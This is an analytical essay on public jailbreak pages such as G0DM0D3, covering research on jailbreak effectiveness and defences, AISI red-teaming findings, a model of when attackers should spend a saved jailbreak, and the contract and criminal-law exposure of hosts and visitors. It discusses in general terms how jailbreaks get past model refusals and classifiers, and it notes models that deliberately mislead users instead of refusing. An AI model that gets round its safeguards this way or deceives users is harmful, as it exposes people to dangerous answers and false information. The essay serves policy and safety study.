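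The 92% figure makes these results look more reassuring than they are. Someone who builds a jailbreak page can choose a method with a low jailbreak tax, and users who compare answers will push the builder towards one. G0DM0D3 makes it easy to compare answers. A visitor who sees ten models agree has some reason to believe the answer, though the models may have learned the same mistake from similar data.

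The experiment also used old models, and its math problems are only a stand-in for criminal tasks. Nikolić and colleagues cite earlier studies with mixed results. StrongREJECT found that jailbreaks made models worse at general-knowledge questions. AgentHarm, which had jailbroken models carry out tasks, found little loss of ability but tested only one jailbreak.

In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) examined answers that four existing benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. Their system breaks an answer into steps, checks each step against the web, identifies which steps depend on others, and scores whether somebody could follow the whole procedure. On three of the four benchmarks, between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled successes were not valid.

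Wu and colleagues also tested the usual ways of scoring jailbreaks on 154 answers that models gave when they chose to mislead the user instead of refusing. The answers looked helpful but should have contained deliberate mistakes. Five existing methods counted between 57% and 96% of them as successes. The new system, which uses a language model as the judge, still counted 42%, so it is better but far from reliable. The researchers did not separately confirm that each answer was wrong.

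Mistakes matter most in long procedures. If each of ten steps has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. At 80% a step, it falls to about 11%. A public tool could therefore give many beginners instructions for dangerous chemistry or biology with at least one wrong step, and most of them wouldn't notice the error.

Mistakes are much less of an obstacle in computer crime and fraud. Someone who runs a faulty script sees an error message and can ask the model to fix it. A fraudulent letter only has to be convincing, and the fraudster can send a thousand and see who replies. In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo examined a criminal AI service and concluded that attackers could use the malicious code it produced as it was or build on it. These are also the crimes for which altered open models are most likely to be good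 enough, so a jailbreak page may be adding useful answers to those criminals can already get.

Researchers could measure the effect on beginners with a fairly simple trial. They could give one group a hosted jailbreak page and another group a search engine and an altered open model, then set both the same harmless task that models had been trained to refuse, as in the work by Nikolić and colleagues. The difference between the groups' results would be the page's uplift for that task. The trial should include the newest commercial models, because a public page has the most to add there.

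## Whether public tools help defenders

A public attack tool can make people safer if it pushes companies to fix the flaws it exploits. The best precedent is probably Firesheep, a browser extension that the programmer Eric Butler released in October 2010. At the time, many websites encrypted their login page but not the pages that followed. On a café's open Wi-Fi, a stranger could copy a user's cookie, a short code that websites use to recognize who has logged in, and take over the account. Experts had known this for years, but Firesheep listed the vulnerable people nearby and let anyone enter their accounts with a double click.

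Facebook began offering encryption for the whole visit in January 2011, and Twitter followed in March. Firesheep must have made the flaw harder to ignore, since anyone could now demonstrate it, but it wasn't the only reason for the change. Google had already made encryption the default in Gmail in January 2010, and Facebook was also dealing with a mass theft of passwords in Tunisia.

The websites could fix the problem completely by encrypting their traffic, which hides the cookie from everyone else on the network. This stopped Firesheep and every other tool that read the same traffic. It inconvenienced almost nobody, because users had no reason to want strangers reading their cookies. Each company could make the change alone, and anyone could check it in the browser's address bar.

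Jailbreaks are harder to deal with. Publication improves protection only if a provider sees the attack, reproduces it and fixes the weakness. The fix also has to cover variants of the attack without making the model refuse too many ordinary requests.

### Seeing and reproducing an attack

A public tool helps defenders most by letting them see the attack. G0DM0D3's code is on GitHub, so providers can read its prompts without waiting for a report, even if they have no channel for receiving one. However, a company that doesn't read emailed reports may not check GitHub either.

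A provider also has to work out which of the many claimed jailbreaks matter. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Xander Davies says the field is hard to follow from outside. Posts on Twitter make models look very easy to break, while some company papers make them look hard to break. A public page contains only the attacks its host chose to publish, which may not include the best ones.

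Researchers have often had trouble reproducing each other's jailbreaks. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) complained in *JailbreakBench* that many researchers withheld their prompts or code, or tested commercial models that kept changing. They therefore created a public archive that stores each prompt with the model's response, the settings and a verdict on whether the attack worked. It includes prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a crowd-sourced website that has since gone offline.

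A public tool has to determine whether each jailbreak worked, and simple automatic checks often get this wrong. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 answers to jailbreak prompts, and the experts agreed about 95% of the time. The researchers then added 100 harmless examples and compared six automatic judges with the experts. A simple program that searches for set refusal phrases was right 56% of the time, and it counted 64% of the answers that weren't jailbreaks as successes. Llama 3 70B, an open model, was right 91% of the time. A host who checks only for standard refusals could therefore announce that a prompt broke forty models and be wrong about many of them.

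### What JailbreakBench did for testing and training

At least one large AI provider has found a public jailbreak collection useful. Within two months of JailbreakBench's release, researchers including the team behind Google's Gemini 1.5 were using parts of it. Chao and colleagues, who created it, hoped that developers would train models on the prompts, as some researchers had already done with other jailbreaks. They sent the prompts and results to leading AI companies before publishing. They argued that the archive gave criminals little help, since the code for most of the attacks was already public and search engines could supply most of the forbidden information.

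Publicity seems to have helped defenders in one case. Chao and colleagues found that the most popular template from Jailbreak Chat worked for 90% of harmful requests on Vicuna, an open model, but for none on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They think OpenAI had probably blocked the template because it was so well known.

That is plausible, but the template also failed every time on Llama 2, an open model that Meta couldn't repair once people had downloaded it. Meta may have trained against the template before release, or Llama 2 may have been very cautious, since it also refused more than 60% of a set of harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones. Blocking the famous template didn't make GPT-4 safe either, because another attack in the archive still worked on it for 78% of harmful requests.

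An archive of old prompts is also an easy test to pass. Chao and colleagues took prompts written for GPT-4 and tried them again after adding a filter called Erase-and-Check. The success rate fell from 78% to 10%, but they warn that the 10% is only a lower bound. An attacker who knew about the filter would write prompts to get past it. Similarly, a provider that blocks every prompt on G0DM0D3 still doesn't know how well it would block new ones.

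### Repair from a few examples

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers aim to notice a new jailbreak quickly and then block others like it, rather than build models that resist every jailbreak, as they had once hoped to do. The more modest aim was reasonable, since people had publicly broken even the best new defences within hours of release.

The researchers tested the idea on six known types of jailbreak and three models: GPT-4o and two small open models from Meta and Mistral. A safety classifier checked each request before the model received it. They gave the defence a few successful examples of each type, then used another language model to write up to 1,000 imitations per type, aimed at different harmful requests. The defence learned from these imitations and from ordinary requests by real users. The researchers then attacked again with fresh examples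 of the same six types and with altered versions like those an attacker might try once the originals stopped working.

Retraining the classifier was the best of the five defences compared. With a single example of each type of jailbreak, it cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for the original types and more than 15 for the altered versions. A jailbreak that had worked 48 times in 100 would work once in 500 after a 240-fold reduction, and about 3 times in 100 after a 15-fold reduction.

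At a 3% success rate, someone who tries 50 times has a 78% chance of getting at least one answer, if the attempts are independent. In practice, similar attempts will tend to fail together, and the provider may close the account before the fiftieth. Still, these results are compatible with Pliny's claim that a few retries make his blocked jailbreaks work again.

A defence that used text-matching rules also did well against the original attacks, but it lost much more of its effectiveness against altered versions. Roughly the same thing happens when a company blocks only the exact wording of a published prompt.

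With the retrained classifier and no imitations, attacks of both kinds still succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% when 1,000 imitations per type were added. So the provider mainly needs one good example, which someone can send in a private email, and enough computing power to imitate it.

All five defences made the system refuse more harmless requests, though the retrained classifier added very few refusals. Peng and colleagues caution that this classifier had probably not seen requests from that group of users before it was retrained, so part of its good result may come from learning what those users tend to ask.

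Later research also suggests that detectors can learn to catch new attacks from a few examples. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that reached its best performance on a new attack after a median of 2 updates, compared with 4 for Meta's Llama Guard. The slowest case took 38. The classifier still scored about 85% on its original test requests, using a measure that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested two detectors for models that accept images as well as text. They couldn't detect a type of attack spread over several messages until they had seen examples of it, but 5 to 10 examples improved them greatly.

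*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) is stronger evidence because it covers a safety classifier in commercial use. The operators retrained the classifier each time a new threat appeared in real traffic. On misinformation about territorial sovereignty, for example, its score rose from about 22 to 99 out of 100. It also scored between 92 and 97 on three published jailbreak methods it had never trained on. AdaptiveGuard did nearly as well on jailbreaks but scored only about 19 on the sovereignty material. Learning to recognise new phrasings of familiar requests doesn't seem to help much when the forbidden subject is new.

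Examples from the service's own users triggered each round of retraining, and the published attacks served only as a test. A provider that monitors its traffic well can apparently learn a lot without a public tool. But some of those users presumably copied their prompts from public collections, so the two sources aren't entirely separate.

According to *Rapid Poison*, Anthropic uses Rapid Response in some of its safeguards, and attackers could corrupt the examples such a system learns from.

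These studies start after somebody has decided to fix a jailbreak. Peng and colleagues say that their approach also depends on how soon the provider notices a jailbreak and how much harm one answer can do. The provider has time to cut off a criminal who needs weeks of help from a model, but if a single answer is enough, a fix the next morning is too late. Putting a new jailbreak on a public page makes this problem worse, because many people can use it in the hours before the classifier is updated to block it.

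### When a repair blocks honest users

In cybersecurity, a broad fix often blocks people who have a good reason to ask, as Anthropic found with its new classifier for Fable 5. OpenAI has responded by refusing less often when the people asking are those who most need answers. In August 2026 it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, described in Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). OpenAI also said it had found serious flaws in a popular mobile operating system, a widely used database and an operating system kernel, and was working to get them fixed. A classifier that blocked every request resembling an attack would hinder this kind of work.

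A public page that adds one more cyber jailbreak may force the provider to either tolerate the jailbreak or annoy legitimate users. Website owners did not face this choice with Firesheep. The choice is easier for providers when the subject is biological weapons, because fewer people have an innocent reason to ask the most dangerous questions.

### How much another jailbreak teaches

In *Do not write jailbreak papers* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Javier Rando, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, argues that most new jailbreaks aren't worth a paper. He compares the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which researchers competed for slightly better scores. He argues that researchers already know that role-play can get past a model's refusals and that patches leave the underlying weakness in place, so they learn nothing from another fictional scenario or a small change that defeats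 a patch. He notes that researchers still test models with GCG, an early automated attack, rather than its marginally better successors.

He makes exceptions for work that finds a new kind of weakness, breaks a defence whose makers claim it is robust, or examines a new kind of system, such as an AI agent.

Some colleagues replied that even minor jailbreak papers bring people into the field and build knowledge. Rando largely agrees, but would rather those people worked on more promising problems. Others said that AI systems were becoming more robust in practice. He accepts this too, but attributes most of the improvement to commercial systems with many hidden components. These systems protect users but make it harder for outsiders to tell whether anyone understands the problem better.

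Past research gives his view some support. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that a decade of research made slow progress even on "toy" problems, such as tiny changes to a picture that fool an image classifier. They think language models have made matters worse, because failures are harder to define and prevent, and it is harder to measure whether a defence has worked. Carlini, who defends publishing attacks, co-wrote the paper, so a person can believe in attacking systems and still think that many attacks teach very little.

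Rando's argument counts heavily against a host who justifies each new prompt as research, but less against a page that reruns old prompts to find out which companies have dealt with them. Even if these tests teach researchers nothing new, buyers still want to know which models fail. A page that sends the same request to fifty models could show them, and companies have little incentive to publish such a comparison themselves. However, buyers would learn just as much if the host ran the tests and published a table of results without letting anyone else use the prompts.

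### Public attacks and private testers

The most detailed evidence on whether safeguards are improving comes from UK AISI, which tests models for the British government, often before release. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have examined. These jailbreaks reliably produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards, so the large drops in accuracy that Nikolić and colleagues measured for some methods are avoidable.

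But some systems have become much harder to break. The institute compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than 7 hours to break the second. The comparison shows how much the best defences had improved, but it doesn't show how fast any one company improved, because the institute doesn't name the models and they may come from different companies.

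The expert broke the first model with a jailbreak that was already public, but needed a new one for the second. A leading company had therefore released a model without blocking an attack that its staff could have looked up. Publishing the attack had not been enough to get it fixed.

Davies credits the later improvement to companies' investment in separate classifiers and extra training, and doesn't think models become safer just by becoming more capable. In data from a public attack competition that AISI ran with the company Gray Swan, a model's score on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. Much of the testing behind the investment was private. Davies' team found and reported jailbreaks in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and in Anthropic's classifiers, and helped the companies fix them.

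The largest improvements seem to have come outside the areas where jailbreakers post the most screenshots, which suggests that public embarrassment was not the main cause. Davies says his team needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. People on Twitter can therefore quickly get something toxic out of a model that looks very robust in its maker's own tests. The companies put their effort into the subjects they considered most dangerous, and screenshots of failures on other subjects don't seem to have changed those priorities much.

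This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Biology is easier to defend without blocking honest users, which could explain part of the difference. Davies also has an interest in showing that testing like his is effective. The private testers benefited from public work too, since they broke the first model with a published attack and used a public competition to compare models.

OpenAI says it had spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to the public in July 2026. Outside testers at AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, including some that let the model carry out long tasks such as developing exploits. These "were often developed within hours", according to OpenAI's safety report, as quoted in *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter for security researchers.

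The testers had far more access than the public. Penligent, a security company, points out that they had extensive information about the system, so a stranger would probably need longer. The time they took also isn't comparable with the 7 hours for the earlier model, because the subject and the testers' access were different. The testers found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI addressed the ones they reported, but the institute expected people to find similar ones.

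Even a fix made privately can go unverified. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI had needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the previous model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. An advantage of a public tool is that anyone can rerun an old prompt after a company announces a fix. The rerun is useful only if the fix covers more than that prompt, which the rerun can't show.

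Private expert testing probably contributed more to the improvement than public tools did, but it leaves most people dependent on what testers and companies choose to tell them. *Policy Pulse* complains that AISI had early access to GPT-5.6 while the American cybersecurity agency CISA and most other defenders did not. OpenAI partly addressed this complaint by publicly disclosing in its safety report that the jailbreaks existed and how quickly the testers had found them, without including the prompts.

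### Attackers who save their jailbreaks

Providers can learn only from jailbreaks that somebody has used or reported. A July 2026 essay, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, argues that this may make safeguards look stronger than they are. An attacker with a very good jailbreak might save it for a more capable model, because using it now gives the provider a chance to detect and block it.

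The essay models this choice with two numbers. The first is the jailbreak's half-life, h, the number of months in which its chance of still working falls by half. The second is T, the number of months in which the models' capability doubles. The essay takes T to be about 4.3, based on figures from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. If using the jailbreak today is worth 1, the expected value of waiting d months is

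value = 2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/T)

A jailbreak's future value depends on the chance that it still works and on what it would be worth if it did. That worth rises by the same amount, equal to its value today, each time capability doubles. A jailbreak that could earn $100 today could earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two.

Waiting a little longer pays as long as the growth in value outweighs the growing risk of losing the jailbreak. The two balance when 1/T equals (ln 2 ÷ h) × (1 + d/T), which gives the best delay:

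d = h/ln 2 − T, or zero if that is negative

| Half-life | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

If T is 4.3, saving a jailbreak makes sense for an attacker only if its half-life is longer than about three months. If the half-life is a year, the attacker should wait 13 months before using it, even though it will more likely than not have stopped working by then.

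Nobody knows the half-life of a jailbreak. The essay mentions an estimate that undisclosed software flaws survive for a median of about five years, but providers can change a classifier much faster than that. However, some of 0DIN's old jailbreaks still worked on Fable 5, so a jailbreak can last from one model to the next. A method may also last much longer than any particular prompt, if an attacker can revive it by changing a few words in the prompt.

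The assumption about value matters just as much. If each doubling of capability also doubled a jailbreak's value, an attacker would never use one whose half-life exceeded 4.3 months, since waiting another month would always look better. The essay says its assumption could be wrong in either direction. Many criminals also need money now. Trim was already trying to sell his scanner, so he is unlikely to wait the 13 months the formula suggests. The model fits a well-funded group better, especially one that already stockpiles software flaws.

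Under the model, exposing jailbreaks seems to have a real benefit. Suppose a group is saving a jailbreak with a half-life of 12 months, and somebody publishes a similar one. If providers respond with a repair that covers variants, the half-life of the group's jailbreak might fall to 2 months. The group would then do best to use it immediately, on a weaker AI model, for an expected value of 1 instead of 1.9. That is better for everyone else, though the harm may come sooner. If the repair already covers the group's jailbreak, the group can no longer use it.

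But publishing a jailbreak shortens the half-life only if it leads providers to make a repair. If they ignore it, the group can keep its own jailbreak for as long as before, and every visitor to the page now has one too. Private reports also shorten the half-life when providers act on them, without giving visitors a jailbreak. Publishing the prompt therefore helps most against a provider that would ignore a private report but give in to public pressure, and even then the host could first try publishing only the results.

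## Contracts, criminal law and liability for the host

A host who publishes working jailbreak prompts, or a visitor who uses them, may breach a contract, commit a crime, do both or do neither. A visitor who jailbreaks a commercial model through G0DM0D3 has usually broken the model provider's rules, which gives the provider a reason to close an account. But that breach isn't in itself a crime, and the host isn't automatically liable for it.

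### What the providers' terms forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid jailbreaking. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users of services such as ChatGPT, say users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits jailbreaking "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Google bans it "except as part of our safety and bug testing programs", but its disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks, which narrows that exception.

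Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They found that the restrictions varied substantially in strictness and specificity, and that security researchers faced particular complications. A visitor who sends one prompt to fifty models is subject to many sets of rules and probably hasn't read any of them.

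OpenRouter, which carries the requests, forbids "bypassing the measures we may use to prevent or restrict access to the Service", according to the text reproduced by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. This rule seems aimed at people who get round a block on OpenRouter itself, whereas a jailbreak gets round a model's refusal. But ConductAtlas also reports that OpenRouter's policy incorporates the terms of whichever company supplies the model. If that is right (ConductAtlas automates much of its analysis), a visitor who jailbreaks Claude through OpenRouter breaks both companies' rules. Anthropic's policy covers that visitor in any case, because it applies to anyone who submits a request to Claude, including through an authorised reseller or somebody else's product.

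A host who has never opened an account with a provider has no contract with it to breach. Few hosts are in this position, because somebody has to test the prompts before publishing them, and testing them is a breach unless the provider has agreed to it. The host commits that breach even if the prompts are never published.

Whether publication is a further breach depends on the wording of the terms. OpenAI forbids individual users to "assist anyone to reverse engineer" its models, but its clause on safety mitigations doesn't mention helping others. A lawyer for OpenAI could still rely on the general ban on harmful or abusive activity. OpenAI could close the user's account even if that argument failed, because it reserves the right to do so if it decides that the person's use could harm anyone, and the user can appeal only to OpenAI.

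An open model that runs on the visitor's own computer requires no account and has no terms of service. Its licence may forbid some uses, but the developer can't switch off a copy, so enforcing the licence would mean finding the user and going to court. A host therefore faces much less contractual risk from jailbreaks of open models than from those of commercial ones, however harmful the answers are.

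### Who loses an account

When a provider reacts to a jailbreak, it acts against the account that sent the request. Who owns that account depends on how the host has arranged payment.

| Arrangement | Account that sends the jailbreak | Who is likely to lose access |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor pastes in an OpenRouter key | The visitor's, at OpenRouter | The visitor |
| Visitor has linked a key from a provider to OpenRouter | The visitor's, at both companies | The visitor, at either or both |
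| Host pays for every request | The host's | The host, and with it every visitor |
| Visitor uses a stolen key | The victim's | The victim, at least at first |
| Visitor runs an open model at home | None | Nobody |

G0DM0D3 works in the first way, so its visitors take most of the risk. Pliny said in 2024 that no provider had banned him, but a visitor without his fame shouldn't expect the same leniency. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page says the company uses automated systems and human reviewers to find attempts to bypass its safety protections. A visitor who also uses the account for work could lose access to it over an experiment that cost a few cents.

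OpenRouter could also suffer. Under a version of OpenAI's standard API customer contract marked May 2025, OpenAI may ask a customer to suspend a user who breaks the rules, and may step in if the customer doesn't act promptly. It may also suspend the customer. If OpenRouter has agreed to similar terms, many jailbreaks from one popular page would give OpenAI a reason to press OpenRouter, and people who use OpenRouter for ordinary work would be affected.

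That contract also forbids customers from transferring API keys to a third party. Pasting a key into G0DM0D3 probably doesn't count as a transfer, because the key stays in the visitor's browser. Using a page that sent keys to its own server would be much closer to a transfer, and the visitor would also risk having the key misused.

A host who pays for the requests is in a far worse position. As the customer, the host is responsible under the contract for whatever people do through the application, and must not permit them to bypass safety mitigations. A host whose page adds the jailbreak to each request could hardly claim not to have permitted this. Anthropic also forbids customers to give access to anyone it has banned, and a host who doesn't know who the visitors are can't reliably comply.

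The host could also owe a lot of money. The contract normally limits what either side can owe the other to what the customer paid OpenAI over the past year, so a host that paid $600 would risk at most $600 in an ordinary dispute. The limit doesn't cover wilful misconduct, or the customer's promise to pay for third-party claims over use that breaks the contract. If a visitor's output injured somebody who then sued OpenAI, the host might have to pay the damages and legal fees without limit. OpenAI normally offers customers some protection against claims that a model's output infringes copyright, but under its *Service terms* (2026), that protection lapses if the customer or its users disabled or ignored the relevant safety features.

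Providers have little reason to pursue a hobbyist who can't pay. A company or university that hosts such a page has more to lose.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, ban or report a researcher who tests in good faith within stated rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Shayne Longpre and 22 other experts asked AI companies to offer one. More than 350 others signed an open letter in support.

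"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company wouldn't sue people who evaluated its models in the public interest and followed established practice for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it wouldn't close their accounts. The technical promise probably matters more from day to day, since a company can close an account in seconds, while a lawsuit is slow and makes the company look bad.

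They also objected to how Meta and Anthropic decided who deserved protection. Both companies reserved the right to judge, in their "sole discretion", whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Such a promise does little to protect researchers whose findings embarrass the company, who need protection most.

A paper with 34 authors, summarised in Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, took this further in March 2025 by supplying legal wording that companies could adopt. Under that wording, a provider would publish rules of engagement and refrain from legal action unless there was evidence that a researcher had broken them. This improves on the sole-discretion clauses, because outsiders can check evidence of a broken rule more easily than a company's opinion of somebody's motives. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the intended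 rules, which come from security research and require researchers to avoid harming users, protect their privacy and report findings responsibly.

The paper also asked providers to accept anonymous reports, pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws, and help set up a central body that would pass reports to every affected company. FLARE-AI and the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose continue this work.

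The providers' 2026 terms offer something closer to permission in advance. Anthropic wants researchers to obtain authorisation before they attempt a jailbreak, though its programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is open to anyone. It also runs a Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved users work with adjusted safeguards. Google's exception covers people taking part in its own programmes. Companies such as HackerOne, which run bug bounties for others, have the systems to receive reports and manage the rules. These arrangements suit a known team with a plan, but they are much less useful to someone who finds a jailbreak by accident and checks the rules afterwards.

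A safe harbour is a poor fit for an open jailbreak page. It depends on testers who can show what they did and why, and who report the results. A visitor to godmod3.ai has agreed to no rules of engagement and will usually report nothing. The visitor may be a student, a buyer comparing models or a fraudster, and the host can't tell a provider which. A safe harbour that covered everyone who used the page would protect the fraudster along with the student, so no sensible provider would offer it. It is still worth the host seeking protection for tests they run and report themselves, but that protection wouldn't cover visitors.

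Even a generous promise not to take action against a host binds only the company that makes it, so a host who tests fifty models would need promises from many companies. A company also can't promise that a prosecutor won't act.

The usual safe-harbour wording has a further gap, as *Policy Pulse* points out, because it covers anti-hacking law but not trade-secret or contract claims. A court order exposed this gap in July 2026. According to *Policy Pulse*, a federal judge in Georgia ordered the security firm Paradigm Shift to take down research it had published a month earlier on an unpatchable iPhone flaw. Magnet Forensics, which had sued, said the research derived from a trade secret that one of its former contractors had seen. Paradigm Shift maintains that the work was independent, but the judge thought Magnet likely to succeed on both its trade-secret and its contract claims.

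A jailbreak host could run into the same trouble by publishing a prompt that he had reported under a bounty programme's confidentiality agreement, or by including a provider's leaked system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company gives its model and often keeps from competitors. Someone who found a jailbreak alone and signed nothing has much less to fear from a case like Magnet's.

### Whether a jailbreak counts as hacking

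The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Congress passed it in 1986, when about 2,000 computers were connected to the internet, according to *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The Act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to "exceed authorized access", but doesn't explain what either phrase means.

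In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court partly explained what the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act means by unauthorized access. Van Buren was a police officer who searched a police database to sell the information. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. People who are allowed to use a computer don't commit this crime merely by breaking rules about what they may do there. They commit it if they obtain information from areas closed to them, such as files, folders or databases.

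Albert, Penney and Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, applied this to prompt injection, a term they use broadly enough to include jailbreaks. If the user has no right to use the model at all, they think liability is almost certain, because obtaining any information through it is then an offence. Good intentions are no defence, even for a researcher trying to help the company.

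Most visitors to a jailbreak page have a right to use the model, because they have an account and are paying for it. Albert and colleagues find the law far less clear for them. The answer depends on whether a language model has separate "areas" and whether a prompt can take a user into a forbidden one. Some passages in *Van Buren* suggest that the user must enter the other area. A person who types into the box provided hasn't entered anywhere new, just as a thief who persuades someone behind a closed door to tell him a secret hasn't entered the room. Other passages suggest that obtaining information from an area that is off limits is enough, however the user gets it. On that reading, getting past a content filter might be a crime.

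Their main example is a prompt that makes a model reveal private training data. The broader reading is most plausible there, because the data already existed and the company was keeping it from users. It fits an ordinary jailbreak less well, because a phishing email that a model writes on request didn't exist beforehand. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) calls it "a stretch" to treat such prompting as hacking, since the user hasn't spoofed a password or bypassed a restriction in the code. It takes the same view of people who retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, because the developer has already given them the whole model. If somebody uses the output to break into another company's website, the break-in may well be a crime under the Act, but the prompt that produced the output isn't.

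An article in Lawfare argues instead that manipulating an AI model can be a cybercrime, though it allows that some manipulation may be protected speech or security research. Albert and colleagues themselves conclude that there is a reasonable case that prompt injection violates the Act, even in good-faith testing. *The Mirage* seems to have the better argument when a paying user runs an ordinary jailbreak. But the question isn't settled, and someone who gets it wrong could end up with a criminal record.

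Other parts of the Act cover damage to a computer. Albert and colleagues think these are unlikely to apply to a prompt that only extracts information, since courts generally don't treat a leak as damage. Someone who uses a stolen key is at greater legal risk. They may be liable under another provision if they access the model without authorisation and cause a loss, which can include the victim's costs of responding. The victim can sue once the loss reaches $5,000.

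It matters for the host's liability who accesses the model. On G0DM0D3, the visitor's browser sends the request with the visitor's key, so the visitor accesses the model. Albert and colleagues discuss a loosely similar case in which an attacker hides a prompt on a website and an innocent person's AI assistant reads it there. They think the attacker's liability becomes harder to establish because somebody else did the accessing. This is only partly reassuring for a host, because the visitor to a jailbreak page knows what it is for and the host has told him. A host who pays for the requests and sends them from his own server accesses the model himself.

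In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Albert and colleagues warn that the department could drop this policy at any time. Companies can also sue. In 2024 OpenAI told a court that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT by using deceptive prompts to gather evidence for its copyright case against the company. OpenAI might describe a pseudonymous jailbreaker the same way.

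*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) raises another American risk, that laws against fraud could reach researchers who feed a model false information to probe its guardrails. It cites the well-known "Grandma jailbreak" as an example. The risk seems remote for a visitor who has paid the normal price for the answer, but legal doubt can still delay harmless research. In *Sandvig v. Sessions*, researchers who planned to give employment websites false information, against the sites' terms, challenged the CFAA in court before going ahead.

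### Supplying the tool

Laws about supplying tools may fit a host better than laws about access, because a host can supply a tool without using it. Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act deals with supplying tools for misuse. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, is similar and makes an exception for testing.

How these laws apply depends partly on whether jailbreaking is hacking. If a visitor commits no computer offence by jailbreaking a model through their own account, a page that helps them do it is hard to describe as a tool for committing one. This argument is weaker if the page is good at producing malware and the host promotes it for that purpose. An exception for testing should be easier to claim for installable software such as garak, where a tester chooses a system and keeps a record, than for a page that anyone can use for any purpose.

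The British government's planned defence to the Computer Misuse Act would protect few researchers. *Policy Pulse* reports that it would cover only British nationals with a particular professional accreditation, or roughly 300 of the country's 69,600 cybersecurity professionals. They could scan systems connected to the internet, but would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, and couldn't use automated tools. That last condition would exclude a page that automatically sends one prompt to fifty models. Jen Ellis, who campaigns for researchers' legal protection, said the plan would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

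Some output is illegal regardless of who requests it or what the contract says. The clearest case is sexual imagery of children, and Britain has moved to criminalise AI tools for producing it. Anthropic bans such material even in fiction and role-play, and says it reports what it detects to the authorities. A host has no research interest worth protecting here, so he should leave out any model or prompt that visitors could use to produce it. If he included one, a statement that the page is for research wouldn't help him.

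Microsoft's action against a group it calls Storm-2139 involved stolen API keys, which sets the defendants far apart from an ordinary research host. Under *Van Buren*, using stolen keys counts as access without authorization. The law is clearest on this point, whatever anybody thinks about jailbreaks. G0DM0D3 instead asks visitors to supply their own key. A host who handed out stolen keys, or built a page around them, would lose that distinction.

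Prosecutors in China pursued the developers of Alien Chat, a companion app. Developers of a companion app set up the character that customers talk to, so they help decide what kind of output every customer gets. A research tool that records which models refuse a fixed set of test questions is very different. G0DM0D3 is closer to the research tool in letting visitors compare models, but closer to the app in giving them whatever they ask for. A host with visitors in many countries can't assume that American arguments about authorisation will matter to a foreign prosecutor who objects to the output.

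### Blame for what strangers do

A host can stay within the law and still be partly to blame for what visitors do. Most people would blame a shopkeeper for selling a kitchen knife used in a murder if the customer had explained his plan at the till, but not otherwise. A jailbreak host falls between these two cases. No visitor has announced a plan, but the page exists to obtain answers that providers meant to block, and among thousands of visitors a few will want them for bad reasons.

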